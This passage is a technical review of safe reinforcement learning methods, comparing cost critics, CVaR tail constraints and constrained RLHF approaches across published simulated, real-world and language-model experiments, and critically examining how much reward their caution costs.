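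With only the critics and no optimistic exploration, the agent still earned higher returns than the baselines, so the critics account for most of that gain. Adding either ORAC's or COX-Q's exploration raised the training cost, though COX-Q kept the increase within the limit. An agent that did not explore optimistically would therefore have been safer during training.

### The driving test

The hardest test used SMARTS, a traffic simulator in which other vehicles react to the agent's car. The car had to overtake on a two-lane highway, turn left at an intersection without traffic lights, or turn left at a T-junction. A collision, leaving the road or driving on the wrong side incurred a safety cost of 10 and ended the episode. Li and colleagues had tried letting episodes continue, but a car that left the road could stay there until time ran out, which filled the replay buffer with useless unsafe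 records.

Each policy trained for 512,000 steps and then drove 2,000 test runs per scenario. A timeout means the car failed to reach its goal within 60 seconds. The ORAC variant has the same type of critics as COX-Q, so the two differ only in how they explore. Unsafe events in training are collisions and departures from the road after the first 5,120 steps.

| Scenario | Measure | SAC-Lag | CAL | ORAC variant | COX-Q |
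|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | Test collisions | 194 | 186 | 97 | 99 |
| | Test timeouts | 2 | 1 | 887 | 0 |
| | Unsafe events in training | 1,570 | 1,544 | 3,215 | 1,665 |
| Intersection | Test collisions | 33 | 23 | 18 | 12 |
| | Test timeouts | 0 | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| | Unsafe events in training | 1,755 | 739 | 3,589 | 1,123 |
| T-junction | Test collisions | 55 | 36 | 28 | 21 |
| | Test timeouts | 0 | 17 | 86 | 5 |
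| | Unsafe events in training | 1,965 | 1,675 | 3,837 | 1,794 |

In overtaking, COX-Q and the ORAC variant had almost the same number of collisions, but the ORAC variant timed out in 44% of its runs. Among runs that did not time out, it collided in 8.7%, compared with 5.0% for COX-Q. During training, the ORAC variant had about twice as many unsafe events as COX-Q in overtaking, and two to three times as many in the other scenarios.

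Against methods without optimistic exploration, COX-Q's advantage was in testing, not training. CAL had fewer unsafe events during training in all three scenarios. COX-Q produced a safer final policy than CAL, but its agent had more accidents along the way. (Li and colleagues ran CAL with one training update per step instead of its usual 20, because more updates made it too cautious when costs were sparse.)

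Each driving policy was trained only once, with one random seed, because training took so long. The 2,000 test runs measure how that one policy drives, but not how much another training run would differ, which could be a lot. Even between these two fixed policies, the difference between 12 and 18 collisions is small enough to be chance. The halving of unsafe events during training is more convincing because it appeared in all three scenarios.

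None of the policies met the cost limit of 0.01 per episode, which allows one unsafe event in 1,000 runs. COX-Q had the best result, at the intersection, with 12 collisions and 2 departures from the road in 2,000 runs, or seven unsafe events per 1,000. Li and colleagues deliberately chose a limit near zero so that the predicted cost would stay above it and the two gradients would often conflict. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether COX-Q can hold training cost to an achievable limit. They also switched off the adjustment based on measured costs, which would have reduced exploration to nothing, and did not truncate the cost quantiles. The results mainly show how COX-Q resolves the conflict between gradients.

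### Where exploration made little difference

On five navigation tasks with a cost limit of 10, COX-Q's exploration method made little difference, with results close to those of the ORAC-style version and the version with no optimistic exploration. Obstacles are sparse in these tasks, so there was rarely a conflict between the reward and cost gradients for the method to resolve. The gradients conflicted less than 10% of the time in the first 200,000 steps, and less than 2% on PointPush1.

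COX-Q ran without truncation here too, because dropping too many quantiles can hinder learning when rewards and costs are both rare. It instead raised its cost estimate based on the ensemble's disagreement and used the CVaR of the result, much as WCSAC uses CVaR. The critics still underestimated cost early in training, and the agent broke the limit both while collecting data and in tests. Later the bias shrank towards zero, and cost fell below the limit in both settings.

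Li and colleagues call this early bias, not exploration, the main bottleneck when costs are sparse. They suggest replaying costly steps more often, but that was not enough in Tetteh and Fleming's test on PointGoal1. The agent also has no costly steps to replay until it has had its first accidents.

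## How much reward does the caution cost?

Each kind of caution described so far rules out some policies that may earn more reward than the ones it allows. Yang and colleagues give the most detailed figures on the lost reward, from tests of the extended version of WCSAC on three Safety Gym tasks.

### WCSAC on three tasks

The easiest task, StaticEnv, has one fixed hazard, one fixed goal and a cost limit of 8. The other two, PointGoal1 and the harder CarButton1, each have a cost limit of 25. Yang and colleagues trained every method ten times, for 1.5 million steps on StaticEnv and 4.5 million on the others, then ran each finished policy for 100 episodes. The table gives the mean return, followed in brackets by the mean cost and the CVaR at α = 0.5. Plain SAC ignores cost. WCSAC with a Gaussian critic at α = 1 is SAC-Lag.

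| Method | StaticEnv (limit 8) | PointGoal1 (limit 25) | CarButton1 (limit 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.87 (18.5, 19.1) | 28.85 (62.8, 71.6) | 21.36 (201.1, 247.1) |
| PPO with a multiplier | −0.76 (6.3, 8.9) | 17.81 (24.5, 30.1) | 0.45 (26.2, 35.1) |
| SAC-Lag | 0.75 (8.0, 13.4) | 23.08 (40.4, 61.2) | 11.45 (65.0, 80.9) |
| Gaussian critic, α = 0.5 | 0.66 (6.2, 7.3) | 19.50 (37.2, 38.3) | 7.06 (58.5, 63.0) |
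| Quantile critic, α = 1 | 0.46 (7.8, 9.6) | 15.46 (23.4, 28.7) | 1.40 (24.0, 32.3) |
| Quantile critic, α = 0.5 | 0.40 (5.1, 7.2) | 9.23 (20.8, 22.6) | 0.64 (16.0, 20.1) |

On PointGoal1, lowering α from 1 to 0.5 with the quantile critic reduced the CVaR from 28.74 to 22.60, which brought it within the limit. The return fell from 15.46 to 9.23, a loss of 40%. On CarButton1, the CVaR fell from 32.34 to 20.13 and the return fell from 1.40 to 0.64. An agent that ignored cost had a return of 21.36 on this task, so both safe policies were barely doing it.

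The loss was smaller in StaticEnv, at 13%. The agents' paths there show that those trained at α = 0.9 or 1 still took some risk near the hazard, within the limit, because it earned them more reward. Those trained at 0.5 were more careful, and those trained at 0.1 avoided the hazard more strictly. StaticEnv is the only task where the Gaussian critic did better than the quantile critic. At α = 0.5 both kept the CVaR within the limit, but the Gaussian version earned a reward of 0.66 and the quantile version 0.40.

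### Two changes in one comparison

On PointGoal1, the CVaR drops from 61.19 with SAC-Lag to 22.60 with the quantile version at α = 0.5. The tail constraint can't be credited with the whole drop, because the critic changed too. At α = 1, the quantile version has the same constraint as SAC-Lag, a mean cost of at most 25. It met that constraint with a mean of 23.41, while SAC-Lag's mean was 40.39.

The new critic accounts for 84% of the drop in CVaR if it is introduced before α is changed, and 41% if it is introduced after. There is no single correct split, because the effect of each change depends on the other, but the critic's share is substantial in both cases. On CarButton1, its share is 80% or 71%, depending on the order. Yang and colleagues suggest that quantile regression improves exploration and avoids overfitting, but they didn't test this explanation.

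SAC-Lag is also a poor baseline for measuring lost reward, because it earned its return of 23.08 on PointGoal1 by exceeding the cost limit by 62%. A fair baseline is a policy whose mean cost meets the limit, such as the quantile version at α = 1 or PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. PPO earned 17.81, and the tail constraint reduced the return by 48% relative to that.

The average cost of the better half of episodes can also be worked out from the table, because the CVaR at α = 0.5 is the average of the worse half and the overall mean lies midway between the two. For the quantile critic on PointGoal1, moving from α = 1 to α = 0.5 lowered the worse half's average from 28.7 to 22.6, while the better half's average rose slightly from 18.1 to 19.0. The tail constraint made costs more even but didn't make the better episodes any safer.

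With the Gaussian critic, the cost of the worse half of episodes fell from 61.2 to 38.3, but the cost of the better half rose from 19.6 to 36.2. These figures imply that at least 92% of episodes exceeded the limit of 25 at α = 0.5. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's comment that this agent was much less likely to have unsafe episodes, though it still had some.

### Where the lost reward goes

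A made-up example separates three sources of lost reward. Suppose a policy with a mean cost of m can earn a return of 10√m, so each further unit of cost adds less return than the last. Costs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, and the cost limit is 25.

| Caution applied | Mean cost | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the mean | 25 | 50.0 |
| Limit on CVaR at α = 0.5 | 17 | 41.2 |
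| The same, with 3 added to the cost estimate | 14 | 37.4 |
| The same, with λ stuck at 2 | 6.25 | 25.0 |

The CVaR is 8 above the mean, so a tail constraint lowers the acceptable mean from 25 to 17. This reduces reward by 8.8. The loss comes from the stricter goal, so even a perfect critic would not avoid it.

An ensemble margin or other overestimate of 3 lowers the acceptable mean by another 3. The policy's true CVaR is then 22, and the unused part of the limit is slack. The designer didn't ask for this extra safety, and it reduces the return by 3.8. Slack tends to grow as α falls, as it did in SpyGame. Yang and colleagues point to evidence that quantile regression estimates the spread and shape of a distribution less accurately than its mean.

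The multiplier can reduce reward more than either. At a mean cost of 14, one more unit of cost adds about 1.3 units of reward, so λ should settle near 1.3. If early violations have left λ at 2, the policy avoids every unit of cost that adds less than 2 units of reward, and its mean cost falls to 6.25. In this example, the leftover multiplier causes half of the total loss of reward, and the stricter goal causes about a third.

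Algorithms can also be too cautious about reward. When Keswani and colleagues made Safe Langevin use the lowest of its six reward estimates instead of averaging across the pairs, the agent's return on the Walker2d velocity task stayed near its starting level. The safety critic wasn't involved, but on a chart of return against cost, the low return would look like a result of the safety constraint.

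### Telling the sources apart

The first step is to compare the limit with a measured value of the same statistic, so a limit on CVaR needs a measured CVaR. The critic's prediction and the multiplier then help to narrow down the cause. (The measured cost has to be discounted in the same way as the prediction.)

| Measured CVaR | Predicted CVaR | λ | Likely cause of the lost reward |
|---|---|---|---|
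| Near the limit | Near the limit | Steady | The stricter goal |
| Well below | Near the limit | Steady | Overestimated cost |
| Well below | Well below | High but falling | A multiplier left over from earlier violations |
| Well below | Well below | Zero | The limit isn't restricting the agent, which may be stuck |

Yang and colleagues measured a CVaR of 22.60 for WCSAC on PointGoal1, which left about a tenth of the limit unused. Between the two quantile versions, return rose by about one unit for each extra unit of CVaR. At that rate, using the remaining 2.4 would raise the return to about 11.6 and cut the loss from 40% to 25%. This is a rough estimate from two points, but it suggests that most of the loss came from the stricter goal.

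Keswani and colleagues got a very different result in 2026 with the same type of critic, the same α and the same limit. On PointGoal1, their WCSAC agents had a mean cost of 3.17 and a return of 5.48, compared with a return of 15.04 for SAC-Lag. They didn't report the CVaR, but a proof in their paper uses a rule that bounds it. Because costs are never negative, the worst half of the episodes can't account for more than the total cost, so the CVaR at α is at most the mean divided by α. The CVaR here is therefore at most 6.3, so at least 74% of the limit was unused.

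Most of the gap to SAC-Lag is therefore probably slack or a failure to learn. We can't tell which from the figures, because the paper gives neither WCSAC's multiplier nor its predicted costs. Keswani and colleagues criticise WCSAC because its penalty will be too weak if the critic underestimates the tail, but their own runs on this task had the opposite problem.

An agent can run close to its cost limit and still miss out on reward. In the building-control test from 2025, McCarthy and colleagues set a cost limit of 720 and α = 0.05. WCSAC's CVaR was 699.7 and ORAC's was 702.8, both close to the limit, but ORAC's reward was better by 118. WCSAC probably fell short partly because it didn't find a better policy, although its reward also varied by about that much between training runs.

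The same test shows that a tail constraint can reduce reward while giving little protection from the rare event that motivated it, in this case a power cut. WCSAC earned far less reward than SAC-Lag. During power cuts, the proportion of time outside the comfortable temperature range was 0.70 with WCSAC and 0.73 with SAC-Lag, and WCSAC left slightly more of the energy demand unmet. Most of the reduction in cost must have come from ordinary hours. The constraint applied to the total cost over a month, so the agent could reduce it in whichever hours were easiest.

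In CarButton1, the quantile version at α = 1 had a mean cost of 24.0, almost exactly the limit, but a return of only 1.40. If standing still earns no reward and incurs no cost, a robot that followed the SAC-Lag policy in a random 37% of episodes and stood still in the rest would have the same mean cost and a return of 4.2. Following SAC-Lag in 15.5% of episodes would give a CVaR at α = 0.5 of about 20 and a return of 1.8, nearly three times what WCSAC earned at that level.

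Nobody would want such a robot, and a moving gremlin might occasionally touch it while it stood still. But the comparison suggests that far better policies existed within both limits, so the stricter goal can't explain why the safe agents earned almost nothing. On PointGoal1, the coin toss does worse than WCSAC, with returns of 13.4 and 6.5 against WCSAC's 15.46 and 9.23.

### Changing the amount of caution during training

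If the right amount of caution depends on how good the critic is, the caution should change as the critic improves. But WCSAC, ORAC and Safe Langevin all keep α fixed. CAL also keeps its confidence factor k fixed, and becomes less cautious only as its ensemble's disagreement shrinks.

Safe SAC (2023), by Jiang and colleagues, adjusts the penalty instead. It adds the accumulated cost to the agent's state and penalises episodes that exceed the limit, with a penalty weight λ that starts at 2. After every batch of episodes, λ falls by 5% if the highest episode cost in the batch is below the limit, and otherwise stays the same. λ stops falling after 58 reductions, just above its floor of 0.1.

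This rule can reduce caution by lowering λ, but it never raises λ again. If the policy becomes unsafe after λ has fallen to 0.5, λ stays at 0.5. A small batch can also miss rare violations, so λ may fall while the policy still occasionally breaks the limit.

Jiang and colleagues report some evidence that the adjustment helps. In a highway simulator, an agent that used the accumulated cost only to filter its actions was safe but too cautious. Adding the penalty with its falling weight fixed the excess caution. This is puzzling, since a penalty gives the agent one more reason to avoid cost. They didn't compare a falling weight with a fixed one in that ablation. In separate runs with fixed weights, large weights made the agent behave as if no episode were allowed to exceed the limit. They say the weight's starting value and floor may need tuning for each task.

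The confidence factor could also change during training. ORAC's factors are fixed, but McCarthy and colleagues suggest varying them in future work, along with making exploration more cautious when the agent is breaking the limit. They describe a method by Moskovitz and colleagues that switches between optimistic and cautious reward estimates when it updates the policy.

Changing α is riskier because α is also part of the goal. Suppose the true costs have a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 10, but the critic predicts a standard deviation of 20. With a Gaussian critic, the predicted CVaR at α = 0.5 is 28, which exceeds a limit of 25, while the true value is 20. Training at α = 0.77 would lower the prediction to about 20 and remove the unnecessary penalty. This correction is legitimate as long as the designer still checks the measured CVaR at α = 0.5. Checking it at 0.77 instead would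 weaken the requirement itself. The check also needs many episodes, since a window of 20 contains only two from the worst tenth.

### What other teams found

Three papers compare WCSAC with SAC-Lag on PointGoal1, all with quantile critics at α = 0.5. Mean costs are in brackets.

| Tested by | Cost limit | Training runs | SAC-Lag | WCSAC | Difference in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 25 | 10 | 23.1 (40.4) | 9.2 (20.8) | −60% |
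| McCarthy and colleagues | 10 | 10 | 35.1 (15.5) | 33.8 (5.0) | −4% |
| Keswani and colleagues | 25 | 5 | 15.0 (20.0) | 5.5 (3.2) | −64% |

The loss in reward ranges from 4% to 64% on nominally the same task. SAC-Lag also exceeded its limit by more than half in two of the three papers and stayed well within it in the third.

McCarthy and colleagues gave WCSAC five cost critics and changed how it calculates CVaR, because the original version can fail to meet a tail limit on complex tasks. They also shortened episodes to 400 steps and made each step cover more simulated time, so the task is not quite the same, although their limit of 10 per 400 steps is the same rate as 25 per 1,000. Lowering α to 0.25 reduced the return by another 5% on PointGoal1 and 29% on PointButton1, so the loss from a smaller α depends heavily on the task, even within one paper. On PointButton1, WCSAC still slightly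 exceeded the tail limit at both settings of α.

On velocity tasks, the tail constraint often didn't seem to reduce return. WCSAC had a higher return than SAC-Lag on five of the six tasks that Keswani and colleagues tested. With the Ant robot, WCSAC's return was 2,846 at a mean cost of 10.6, while SAC-Lag's return was 1,707. The CVaR at 0.5 was at most 21.2, so WCSAC's policy also satisfied SAC-Lag's looser limit. A stricter constraint can't raise the best achievable return, so SAC-Lag's policy must have been well below the best its limit allowed. Differences like this reflect how well each algorithm trained as much as they reflect each constraint's effect on return.

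Jiang and colleagues report that Safe SAC had similar costs to WCSAC and higher returns on most of their tasks. On StaticEnv, the only task in both papers, the two methods performed about the same. Each result is an average over five training runs, and the paper shows the comparison only as curves. They ran WCSAC at α = 0.9, which they considered the best setting for both reward and cost. At that level the CVaR can be at most 11% above the mean, so the comparison is a weak test of how well the methods control the tail of the cost distribution.

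They credit the higher returns to Safe SAC's pairs of critics and its bonus for randomness. The extended WCSAC also has paired reward critics and the same kind of bonus, so these features explain the difference only if the version they ran lacked them. Safe SAC's access to the cost accumulated so far is a more likely explanation.

Researchers choose the settings for the methods they compare against as well as for their own, and these choices vary widely. Wu and colleagues ran WCSAC at α = 0.1 when they compared it with CAL in 2024. This setting is far more cautious than the α = 0.9 used in the Safe SAC comparison, but both sets of results appear under the name WCSAC. Similarly, Li and colleagues ran CAL in the 2026 driving tests with far fewer training updates than Wu and colleagues had used, so the two sets of CAL results describe different versions of the method. The driving tests also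 show that costs can mislead when reported alone, because a car that times out before reaching its goal has few chances to crash.

CVaR is at most the mean cost divided by α, so a low enough mean guarantees that the tail limit was met. At α = 0.5 and a limit of 25, any mean up to 12.5 guarantees this for the episodes tested. In the comparison by Keswani and colleagues, WCSAC met the tail limit on six of the ten tasks and broke it on one, and the mean costs can't settle the other three. Safe Langevin met it on seven, and the other three are undecided, including the Hopper velocity task, where its mean was 12.53.

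How a paper combines its training runs can also change whether a method meets its cost limit. Suppose nine of ten trained policies always have a cost of 10 and the tenth always has a cost of 100. Pooling all the episodes gives a CVaR at 0.5 of 28, which exceeds a limit of 25. Averaging the CVaRs of the individual policies gives 19, which meets it. Yang and colleagues pool their episodes, while McCarthy and colleagues appear to average over runs, so their CVaR figures aren't directly comparable.

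Running more test episodes helps with only part of this problem. A policy that has an accident in one episode out of 100 has a 74% chance of getting through 30 test episodes without one, and almost no chance of getting through 1,000. But 1,000 episodes from ten training runs still test only ten independent policies. If one training run in 20 produces a dangerous policy, ten runs have a 60% chance of producing none, however long each policy is tested.

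## Have these methods been used outside simulators and on language models?

Nearly all the results so far come from simulated robots, vehicles and buildings. Two teams also tested their methods in the real world, one on an advertising platform and the other on a wheeled robot.

### A live trial in online advertising

Wu and colleagues tried CAL, their ensemble method, on automated bidding, where advertisers set a target return on investment (ROI) and a platform bids for advertising slots for them. For each bid, the policy multiplies a standard bid by a number it picks between 0.5 and 1.5. The reward is the amount advertisers pay, and the constraint is their ROI targets, so the harm is a poor return for advertisers. The paper doesn't name the platform, but most of its authors worked at Meituan, a Chinese delivery and local-services company that also supported the research.

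The trial ran live for four weeks and produced 51.2 million bidding records a week from 47,244 advertisers. The policy could change only once a week, when it trained on a sample of past records, so if it missed its targets, it would keep missing them until the next update. Each advertiser switched between policies from different algorithms so that differences between advertisers would not distort the comparison.

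The table shows payments for the last two weeks, with the ROI violation rate in brackets. Wu and colleagues rescaled the payments to protect the platform's data. CUP (2022) is an on-policy method that corrects each policy update to satisfy the constraint.

| Method | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| CAL | 208.7 (18.2%) | 226.4 (17.3%) |
| CUP | 59.5 (20.9%) | 95.8 (19.5%) |
| SAC with a PID-controlled multiplier | 29.7 (23.1%) | 58.2 (23.1%) |
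| CVPO | 25.2 (21.4%) | 51.1 (20.5%) |
| WCSAC | 0 (22.6%) | 25.6 (22.7%) |

CAL had the highest payments and the lowest violation rate in both weeks, although at 17% it was still far from meeting every target. WCSAC, the only method here with a tail constraint, had the lowest payments and one of the highest violation rates.

The size of CAL's lead is hard to judge. WCSAC's payment of 0 probably means the rescaling subtracted a baseline, since a policy that spent nothing would have no ROI to measure. If so, the ratios between methods are meaningless. CAL's own payments fell from 656 in the first week to 226 in the fourth, and the paper doesn't explain why. It also gives no spread between runs and no figures for the platform's existing bidding system.

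CAL needed some changes for this task. Revenue counts as a negative cost, so a campaign starts in violation of the constraint and meets its target only as sales come in. Because the limit applies to a ratio, the algorithm compares the target with a ratio of the reward and cost estimates instead of the cost estimate alone. The appendix defines ROI as revenue over payments in one place and payments over revenue in another. This is probably a slip, but it makes the constraint hard to check.

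### A robot trained in simulation

Kim and Oh (2022) tested their CVaR-constrained policies on a real Jackal robot. They trained the policies in simulation, with eight obstacles placed at random in each episode. Without further training, the robot then drove to a series of goals on a walled course with randomly placed boxes. An episode ended in failure if the robot came within 0.2 metres of an obstacle.

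TRC and its off-policy version had no violations or failures in ten episodes, while CPO, which limits the mean cost, had a failure. Kim and Oh conclude that preventing failures requires a constraint on a risk measure, but ten episodes are too few to support this, since a policy that fails a quarter of the time has a 6% chance of completing ten episodes without a failure. They also left out WCSAC and another CVaR method, CPPO, because those agents had frozen in simulation, so the test provides little evidence about CVaR constraints in general.

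The test used a real robot, but only to run policies that had already been trained. All the training accidents happened in simulation, and the safety critic was not used while the robot was driving.

### An ordinary cost critic for a power grid

In *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a version of SAC with a simpler kind of critic to reroute electricity by switching lines and reconfiguring substations. They used Grid2Op, a power-grid simulator, so their results don't show how the method performs on a real grid.

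One critic estimates reward and another estimates safety cost. The safety cost comes from two fractions: the share of buses (connection points) with a voltage outside the allowed range and the share of lines carrying more than their capacity. If 2 of 36 buses are out of range, the first fraction is 0.056. These fractions give the agent more information than a hard limit would, because they measure how widespread the problem is and not only whether a step was allowed.

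They don't measure how severe an overload is, because a line 1% over capacity counts the same as one 50% over. A critic of expected cost also can't reveal rare, widespread failures.

The method also uses a large language model to rewrite some unsafe or poor records in the replay buffer, and the simulator checks each rewritten action. Zhang and colleagues report that, on networks of 36 and 118 buses, the method achieved higher reward, longer survival and lower safety cost than SAC and several variants, including ones with safety features.

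### Limiting the average harm of a language model's answers

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a language model. A reward model learns from these comparisons to score answers, and the language model then trains to get higher scores. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, collects separate judgements of helpfulness and harm and trains a cost model on the harm judgements. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes, the language model then maximises average reward subject to a limit on average cost, using a Lagrange multiplier that changes during training. Another penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

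The cost model learns through the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability that answer A is more harmful than answer B as

1 / (1 + e^(−(C(A) − C(B)))),

where C is the predicted cost. A difference of 2 gives a probability of 88%.

The usual limit on the average cost is zero, and harmless answers have negative costs, so several of them to ordinary prompts can offset a very harmful answer to another. For example, if 99 answers out of 100 have a cost of −3 and the other has a cost of 200, the average is −0.97, which meets the limit. In Safety Gym, safe steps can't offset unsafe ones because they have a cost of 0.

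An alternative is to limit the cost of every possible answer. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that this problem is hard to solve with neural networks, so many methods limit the expected cost instead. As a compromise, rectified policy optimisation (2024) applies the limit to each prompt and counts only the cost above it. If each answer in the example came from a different prompt, the harmless ones would count as 0 and the average would be 2, which is over the limit.

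Another follow-up paper, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), enforces the limit by balancing reward against cost while the language model generates its answer, leaving the model's weights unchanged.

### Adding a confidence margin

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address the risk that an average from a limited sample is too low. Their method, HC-RLHF, first trains the language model under the constraint

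average cost + K × standard deviation ≤ limit.

This estimate resembles CAL's, except that it uses the standard deviation across answers instead of across critics, and K shrinks as the number of samples grows. The second step is a safety test on prompts kept out of training. The algorithm calculates an upper confidence bound on the model's average cost and returns the model only if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution. If the test's statistical assumptions hold, the probability of returning a model whose average cost exceeds the limit is at most δ, which the designer chooses.

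The guarantee covers only the average cost, not the tail of the distribution. In the example with one answer of cost 200, the standard deviation is about 20. With 4,000 test prompts and δ = 0.1, the upper bound is −0.97 + 1.28 × 20.2/√4,000, or about −0.56, so the model passes. The training constraint is stricter: with a batch of 64 answers, the published settings would make K about 0.69, close to the factor of 0.80 in the Gaussian formula for CVaR at α = 0.5. Training would therefore penalise the spread of costs, but only as a side effect of small batches.

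The zero point of the cost scale is another weakness. Adding 5 to every cost leaves all the Bradley–Terry probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine which answers have a cost above zero. Safe RLHF therefore adds training terms that raise the costs of harmful answers and lower those of harmless ones. HC-RLHF omits these terms, so its guarantee applies to a limit whose meaning is partly arbitrary. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues also acknowledge that the guarantee assumes the same mix of prompts in training and deployment, an assumption that may fail if users rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.

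In 30 trials with δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model. If its true failure rate were 10%, it would have had a 4% chance of doing this well in independent trials, but these trials used resampled data and were only partly independent. In another experiment, with one run at each of five limits, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF met the three loosest and missed the two strictest. When GPT-4 judged answers to 100 prompts, it rated HC-RLHF's answer less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%. HC-RLHF also won more of the helpfulness comparisons, 55% to 30%, so its extra caution did not appear to make it less helpful in this comparison.

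### Limiting the worst answers

Risk-averse fine-tuning, by Chaudhary and colleagues (2024), builds CVaR into the RLHF objective. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the training as steering the model away from the answers with the lowest rewards. The method doesn't set a separate limit on cost.

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that training on the tail with simple sampling discards every answer outside the tail, which at α = 0.05 means 95 out of 100. The paper's method learns to sample low-reward answers more often, so that rare failures contribute more training updates.

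Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, constrain the whole distribution of costs. Their method, RAD, compares the language model with a reference model, usually the version before this stage of training. It computes the quantiles of each model's costs and requires

average over τ of max(0, reference quantile − new quantile) ≥ κ,

where κ is the required improvement, 10 in the experiments. Weights on the quantiles can focus the constraint on the tail, and one choice of weights corresponds to CVaR. Because the constraint uses differences, adding a constant to every cost doesn't affect it.

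The formula counts improvements but ignores quantiles that get worse. If costs fall by 12 at 90% of the quantiles and rise by 50 in the top tenth, the equally weighted measure is 10.8 and the model meets the constraint, even though its worst answers have become much worse. The CVaR weights would detect this because they count only the top quantiles. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee requires the worsening to vanish, but say it typically approaches zero by the end of training.

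The RAD experiments used a model with 3 billion parameters, trained three times for each version of RAD. The cost model rated 97% of the CVaR version's answers as safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 55% for the reference model. The CVaR version had a lower tail cost than Safe RLHF, but it had a higher average cost and a lower win rate under the reward model. The paper says that RAD models consistently gave more safe answers than the baselines, but two of the seven RAD versions had lower averages than Safe RLHF, at 92% and 88%.

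The same cost model was used to train these language models and to score their answers. A more independent test used HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The CVaR version's answer was rated less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 28.6% of comparisons and more harmful in 24.9%, with the rest tied. Each rate varied by about 7 percentage points between training runs, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

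### One score per answer

RLHF usually treats a whole answer as a single step, as Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues note. The cost model scores the finished answer once, and that score is the entire cost-return, so bootstrapping is unnecessary and errors can't build up from step to step. HC-RLHF and RAD sample two answers to each prompt and use each answer's score as the baseline for the other, instead of training a safety critic.

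CVaR and confidence margins can be used directly with language models, because they apply to any set of costs. The selection effect also occurs there, since training favours answers whose cost the cost model underestimates. These errors are harder to correct than in a simulator, which records the true cost of a collision. If a cost model gives a harmful answer a low score, nothing in the language model's training reveals the mistake. Sampling more answers only repeats the error, so the designer needs new human judgements.

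### When the cost itself comes from comparisons

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) argue that Bradley–Terry models underestimate cost when its distribution has a heavy upper tail. They say heavy tails arise in robot tasks because a robot that has just hit an obstacle is likely to be in danger again soon. A model trained on comparisons learns the order of costs better than their size, and tends to produce a symmetric distribution whose mean is too low.

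The formula may be one reason. If the predicted costs of two episodes differ by 5, the model gives the correct order a probability of 99.3%. Increasing the difference to 50 would reduce the training loss by less than 0.01, so training does little to make the model predict that one episode was far worse.

In Li, Ruan and Geng's method, PbCRL, people also label episodes as safe or unsafe. Ordinary training pushes the predicted cost of an unsafe episode above 0, while PbCRL pushes it above a margin δ, which is a cost rather than a probability. At a predicted cost of 1, the upward push is 0.27 without the margin and 0.5 with δ = 1. The researchers prove that the margin raises the predicted costs of unsafe episodes, but not that those predictions are accurate. In their experiments, δ = 2 made the policy too cautious.

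The table shows the true average costs of the trained policies on three simulated navigation tasks. All of them used a Lagrange multiplier.

| Task (limit) | Trained on true costs | Standard preference model | PbCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (20) | 20.7 | 27.0 | 18.5 |
| Push (35) | 36.2 | 41.9 | 34.9 |
| Button (40) | 38.3 | 50.8 | 37.5 |

With the standard model, the policy exceeded the limit on all three tasks. PbCRL met every limit, with returns 3% to 4% lower on Goal and Button and 22% lower on Push. Its predicted cost distributions were closer to the true ones, which supports the explanation. Lowering the limit for the standard model also reduced costs, but gave a worse trade-off between cost and return. In practice, a designer wouldn't know how far to lower it, because the true limit is known only through people's labels.

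PbCRL adjusts δ during training so that the predicted share of unsafe episodes matches the labelled share. This corrects how often the model predicts danger, but not its estimates of how severe the danger is. The method also assumes that people's judgements are consistent and noise-free.

The problem with the formula still applies to a single answer that gets one score, although the argument about cascades doesn't. A cost model might score the answer with a true cost of 200 at only 8. The CVaR at α = 0.01 would then also be 8, and a disaster would count as a moderate violation of a tail constraint.

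Li, Ruan and Geng ran a preliminary test of PbCRL on a language model with 1 billion parameters. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, PbCRL had a harmlessness win rate of 82.1%, compared with 76.5% for Safe RLHF. The average costs were almost equal, at −3.03 and −2.97, and the paper gives no figures for the tail of the cost distribution, so the higher win rate may not reflect any improvement in the worst answers. The language models trained with HC-RLHF, RAD and PbCRL had at most 3 billion parameters, and none of the three papers reports a deployment.
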